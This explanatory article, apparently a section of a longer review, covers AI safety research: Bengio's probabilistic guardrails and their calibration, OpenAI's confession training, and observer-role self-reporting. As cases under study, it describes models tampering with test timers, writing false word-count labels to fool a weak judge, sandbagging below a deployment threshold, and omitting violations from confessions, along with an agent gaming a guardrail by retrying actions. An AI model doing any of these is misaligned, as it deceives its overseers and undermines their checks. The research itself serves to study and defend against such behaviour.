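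Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns for each user. If each of these 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that all of them would occur would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for causing harm.

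The paper presents the calculation as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors often share a cause. A predictor that has learned to treat manipulation as emotional support could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one mistake. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Red-teaming, where testers search for failures, could show that R is large but couldn't prove that it is small.

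The theorem also covers only part of what a developer needs from violation estimates. A single underestimate can lead a model to reveal a customer's address, even without a coordinated pattern of errors, and the paper excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Preventing such mistakes requires accurate estimates. The paper argues that the predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation, but the posterior can also be wrong if the data contain too little information about a hazard.

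### Missing theories, costly posteriors and blocked actions

Both papers assume that the true theory is among those considered. The 2026 paper argues that theories of any length written in natural language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model. It favours a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length, which makes the earlier bound much harder to use. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and a 99% guarantee needs an α below about 10⁻³². The method would then keep extremely implausible theories, and at least one of them would probably predict a violation for almost any action. The 2026 guardrail avoids this by averaging over theories, but it gives up the upper bound.

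Computing an exact posterior over so many theories is impossible in practice. Both papers propose training a neural network to approximate it, and the 2026 paper adds wider safety margins and more abstention where the approximation is poor. The 2026 paper also argues that approximation errors don't give the predictor a motive to steer the world. That argument is reasonable for the predictor, but an agent can still exploit the predictor's errors. If an agent keeps proposing actions until one passes the guardrail, the predictor is more likely to have underestimated that action's risk. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper's guarantees don't cover adversarial queries.

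Neither paper settles how many useful actions the guardrail would block. The 2024 paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence that some actions are safe. The 2026 guardrail does not count any risk that would exist even if the system withheld its answer, so it doesn't refuse just because the situation is already dangerous. Its developers still have to choose the thresholds, and the paper describes the trade-off without resolving it.

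Another objection is that the predictor might hold knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the explainer has to put its reasons into statements, and that training penalises inconsistent probabilities. They accept that these measures can't uncover knowledge that the model never expresses in words.

### Evidence from language models

Neither paper trained or tested a language model with these methods. The 2026 paper sets out requirements instead of a complete algorithm and leaves empirical testing to future work. It suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on the paper's data and loss could provide some evidence.

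*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current models already have one of the properties this training is meant to produce. A model should give the same probability whether it answers directly or averages over the possible values of an unobserved fact. In one task, the model estimates the probability that a claim is true, given reports from sources with known track records. In separate prompts, it estimates how likely a source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it isn't. On 90 test items, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the averages calculated from its separate answers by 0.08 log-odds, or about 1.5 percentage points. The gap was 0.12 log-odds for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

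Consistency didn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the true probabilities by 0.34 log-odds, about four times its inconsistency. Within each model, though, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a developer could use inconsistency to flag doubtful estimates without knowing the right answer. The gaps were largest when a claim combined several linked parts and the evidence was in words instead of numbers, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Many written rules require that kind of reasoning, but none of the items asked whether a response broke a rule.

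Safety classifiers come closer, because they give a probability that a message or response is harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a classifier that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The first had an ECE of 4.3%. The second gave probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so a developer had almost no room to adjust its threshold.

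Because ECE is an average, a low value can hide errors among the actions a guardrail allows. Suppose a model gives 900 actions a 50% chance of breaking a rule, and half of them do. It gives another 100 a 2% chance, and 12 of them do. Its ECE is only 0.01, but a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow only those 100 actions, and 12% of them would be violations. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) makes this point formally and also shows how much calibration can vary between tasks. Jev, the commercial decision model described earlier, had an ECE of 0.034 on a content moderation dataset and 0.29 on a dataset for ranking scientific documents.

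## Training models to report their own rule violations

A guardrail estimates the risk of a violation before a model acts, but a developer can also ask the model afterwards which rules it broke. The model may have information that a judge lacks, such as that it guessed a number it claimed to have calculated. But if admitting a violation lowered its reward, training would teach it to deny violations. In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that the model write a second output, called a confession, that is rewarded only for honesty.

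### How confession training works

After the model has answered the user, a system message asks it for a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes three parts:

- a list of the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

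OpenAI added confessions to the reinforcement learning of a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025. For each training prompt x, the procedure is:

1. The policy reasons about the prompt and writes an answer y.
2. About three quarters of the time, the usual judge scores y for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on, and training reinforces the answer according to that score.
3. The rest of the time, the answer gets no score. The policy receives the request for a confession and writes one, z. A separate judge reads x, y and z, but not the policy's private reasoning, and scores z. Training applies this score only to the confession.

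The one-quarter share for confessions comes from ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The judge scores a confession on whether its list of objectives is complete, its analysis is accurate and it mentions the relevant uncertainties. The judge has no answer key. If OpenAI knew for certain which answers broke a rule, it could penalise those answers directly.

Suppose the model passes a coding test by tampering with the timer that measures its program's speed. If a single reward covered both the answer and the confession, and fell from 1 to 0 when the model admitted tampering, the model would earn more by not confessing. With separate rewards, the tampering still earns 1 whenever the usual judge misses it, and an honest confession earns its own reward. Confession training therefore does not discourage the tampering itself.

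### Why an admission should earn more than a denial

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept that a policy can fool the confession judge. They argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the reward:

1. The confession can't change the reward for the main answer, so an admission costs nothing there.
2. A model that cheated on purpose can easily show how it did so, while a convincing denial needs a story that fits the evidence.
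3. A judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.
4. An honest confession therefore earns more on average than a dishonest one.

In their example, a model faces a hard programming problem. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more reward on average. Suppose that denying the trick would also fool the confession judge half the time. Admitting it then earns more than denying it if the confession judge accepts the admission more than half the time, and the model can describe the trick without solving the problem.

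Let h be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and d the chance that it accepts a denial. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, admitting a violation earns more on average whenever h > d. This condition can fail when violations are hard to detect and hard to explain. Suppose a model alters a measurement so subtly that the judge accepts a denial 99% of the time, but rejects an honest admission 10% of the time because it misunderstands the explanation. A denial then earns 0.99 and an admission 0.90. The model could also avoid an outright denial by accurately listing a few small faults and leaving out the altered measurement, which would look to the judge like a complete confession.

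A penalty for omissions could restore the incentive. If the model loses k points when the judge catches a denial, denying earns an average of 0.99 − 0.01k, which falls below 0.90 once k is above 9. If the judge catches only one denial in a thousand, k has to be above 99. Such large, rare penalties can make training unstable, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel their size, as with confidence targets. OpenAI's researchers have said they are working on a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering, and on giving the confession judge more computing time than the policy, which would lower d.

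### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately training a model against a weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The prompts set the number of words in each sentence. One asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. Because the judge was bad at counting, the model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not it was correct. In the translated letter that OpenAI published, one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. The model's reasoning shows that it expected the counts to be only approximate.

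The model wrote in its confession that it had described the sport as requested but had not met the word counts, despite the labels.

As training went on, the judge missed more and more of the failed answers, while the share of failed answers that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also highly accurate for answers that met the word counts, so the model did not reach that figure by admitting failure every time.

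This fits the claim that admissions are easy to check, because even a poor counter can recount one sentence when told that it is wrong. It is also a favourable case, because word counts are plain facts and the model had reason to know that its labels were unreliable. OpenAI didn't repeat this experiment without the confession reward, so it is uncertain how much of the rise came from that reward. A model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it, even without training to confess.

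### How often the model confessed

OpenAI then tested the trained model on 12 evaluations unlike its training tasks. They included attempts to make the model hallucinate or break instructions, and an impossible request for a script that takes essentially no time to run. In 11 of the 12, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

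The most widely quoted result is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, which is the share of all responses, averaged over the evaluations, in which the model broke a rule and didn't confess. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* gives the correct figure and describes these as cases where the model "broke a rule and then hid it", but it is easy to misread the figure as the share of violations that the model concealed. A model would score 4.4% if it broke rules in 44% of responses and confessed nine times out of ten, or if it broke them in 4.4% of responses and never confessed.

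*OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, a post on a personal blog, puts the average confession rate after misbehaviour at about 74%, which would leave about a quarter of violations unreported.

The five hallucination tests show why both kinds of error matter. The table gives shares of all responses, as *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports them.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
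|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed after about 21% of the responses that contained none, so someone who followed up every confession would find that more than one in five was false. (The four shares add up to only 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.)

False confessions also happen without confession training. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to each trait on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models confessed on none or one. Some of those confessions may have been true, since language models invent citations even without being trained to. To be sure that a confession is false, a tester has to check what the model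 does.

### What the training changed

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked, before any confession training. In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues used a newer training run and had a separate judge sort the confessions into five groups, according to whether the model named the bad behaviour as the reason it failed an objective, mentioned it elsewhere, reported being unsure whether it had happened, left it out, or denied it. Training made little difference when the model hadn't behaved badly, but when it had, the trained model more often named the behaviour as a failure and less often reported only uncertainty.

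Confessions appeared to get worse in one evaluation, which tested sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). Its prompts state that a model scoring above 50% will not be deployed. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the limit. This omission is more serious than "borderline" suggests, because only the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary failure. Without knowing the motive, a developer might conclude that the model needed more maths training.

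Most of the missing confessions in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore work best for faults the model can recognise, such as leaving "known obstacles" out of a report on its work, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes did. They are much less useful when a model confidently believes something false.

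The same finding makes it hard to say whether training made the model more honest. OpenAI's researchers found no intentional omissions in the model's failed confessions, either before or after confession training. If the model wasn't concealing violations before training, training probably improved its confessions by making them more thorough. That is valuable, but it is weak evidence of how a model that does conceal violations would respond to the same training.

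Longer confessions may explain part of the gain. The training judge tended to favour them, and a longer text gives any judge more sentences to count as an admission. False confessions did rise slightly in some evaluations. But the evaluations used different judge prompts from training, each about one specific behaviour, so the model can't simply have learned to satisfy the training judge.

A stricter test would start with a model that lies when questioned and see whether training on unrelated tasks makes it stop. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. They trained a model to give honest reports in ordinary chat, which raised its average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests. Three of those tests used models that had learned to lie through earlier training. The researchers also tried a specially marked block of text reserved for honest statements, much like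 a confession. No version of this block did better than ordinary honesty training, and the model told the same lies inside the block as outside it.

That result is evidence against the idea that giving a separate output its own reward is enough to make it honest. OpenAI's experiments used a stronger model and reinforcement learning, so the two results may not conflict. Barak and colleagues point out that confession training needs no special datasets, because the judge works without an answer key. They hope to run it alongside all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, but as of January 2026 they had not yet tested whether the results hold at that scale.

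### Giving the report to a separate role

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence for a separate output. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same parameters as the assistant but answers questions about it in the third person, such as whether the assistant ran the code it claims to have run. The answers used to train it come from samples of the assistant's behavior, whereas OpenAI's confession judge is given only the conversation and the confession.

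In one training task, the observer predicts how likely the assistant is to show some behaviour after a specific change to the prompt. The researchers sample the assistant's responses to the changed prompt, estimate how often the behaviour occurs, and reward the observer using a Brier score that compares its prediction with that frequency. The task combines self-reporting with the calibration rewards described earlier.

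The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect sycophancy, lies, reward hacking and similar behaviour in the original assistant's responses.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| External model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

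The separate role helped, although most of the improvement over the untrained assistant remained without it. The paper didn't test confession training itself. Two larger models trained on the observer's data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing the assistant's parameters gives the observer useful information. But both models did worse than the external model in the table, which had no such training, so part of the gap may come from the choice of models.

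These results don't show whether the observer's probabilities are calibrated. The AUROC of 0.907 comes from token probabilities when the observer answers immediately. When it reasoned before stating a probability, its AUROC was 0.823, about the same as that of an external model reading the conversation (0.822). All the results are for one assistant, and the reward-hacking test had only 40 items.

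Training the observer also changed the assistant, whose AUROC on questions the researchers put to it directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. This side effect was welcome, but it means the two roles influence each other, and the researchers warn that bad habits in the assistant could spread to the observer.

Confessions have the same weakness, since one set of parameters produces both the answer and the confession. Rewarding them separately stops an admission from lowering the answer's score, but confession training can still change later answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays off while the main model writes its answer, so training the adapter can't affect those answers. Changes to the main model could still affect the reviewer, because the adapter works on top of it.

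### What a confession leaves out

A confession covers only the objectives the model lists and the kinds of fault it is asked about. Barak and colleagues accept that a model could answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem nobody asked about. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, might reveal such a problem by accident. But confessions also worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

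Barak and colleagues compared confessions with chains of thought by giving a monitoring model one, the other or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions helped. In some of the tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. A confession might not mention this influence, because being influenced by a hint doesn't necessarily break a rule.

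It is also hard to train a model to report what it did instead of what a checker would conclude from the visible evidence. The two kinds of report earn the same reward as long as the checker is right. When the checker misses a violation, a report that denies the violation earns more than one that admits it. Paul Christiano and colleagues called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021.

OpenAI's researchers reply that a policy can rarely predict which false statements the judge will accept, so admitting the violation is safer. This is again the condition h > d, which is most plausible for obvious cheating, such as false word counts, and least plausible for violations that a careful human reviewer would miss.

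A confession also comes after the violation. If an agent has deleted a customer's files, an honest account may help someone restore them, but it won't prevent the deletion. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes training agents to raise an alarm while they are misbehaving, rather than waiting to be asked afterwards.

A confession also doesn't give a calibrated probability. The model marks each objective as met or not met and describes its doubts in words, so a developer can't choose to review every answer with more than a 5% chance of a violation. The model could instead state a probability for each objective and be graded with a Brier score, but it would then be predicting the confession judge's verdicts. It could also improve its average score by listing many trivial objectives it had certainly met, such as "reply in English".

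ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to punish the violations they reveal could make confessions less effective, because training would then favour both models that behave and models that misbehave and hide it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* likewise advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant. Developers can more safely use confessions to fix the task that rewarded the violation. In the chef's letter, for example, the confession reveals that the judge accepts false labels, and a developer could replace that judge with a program that counts the words.
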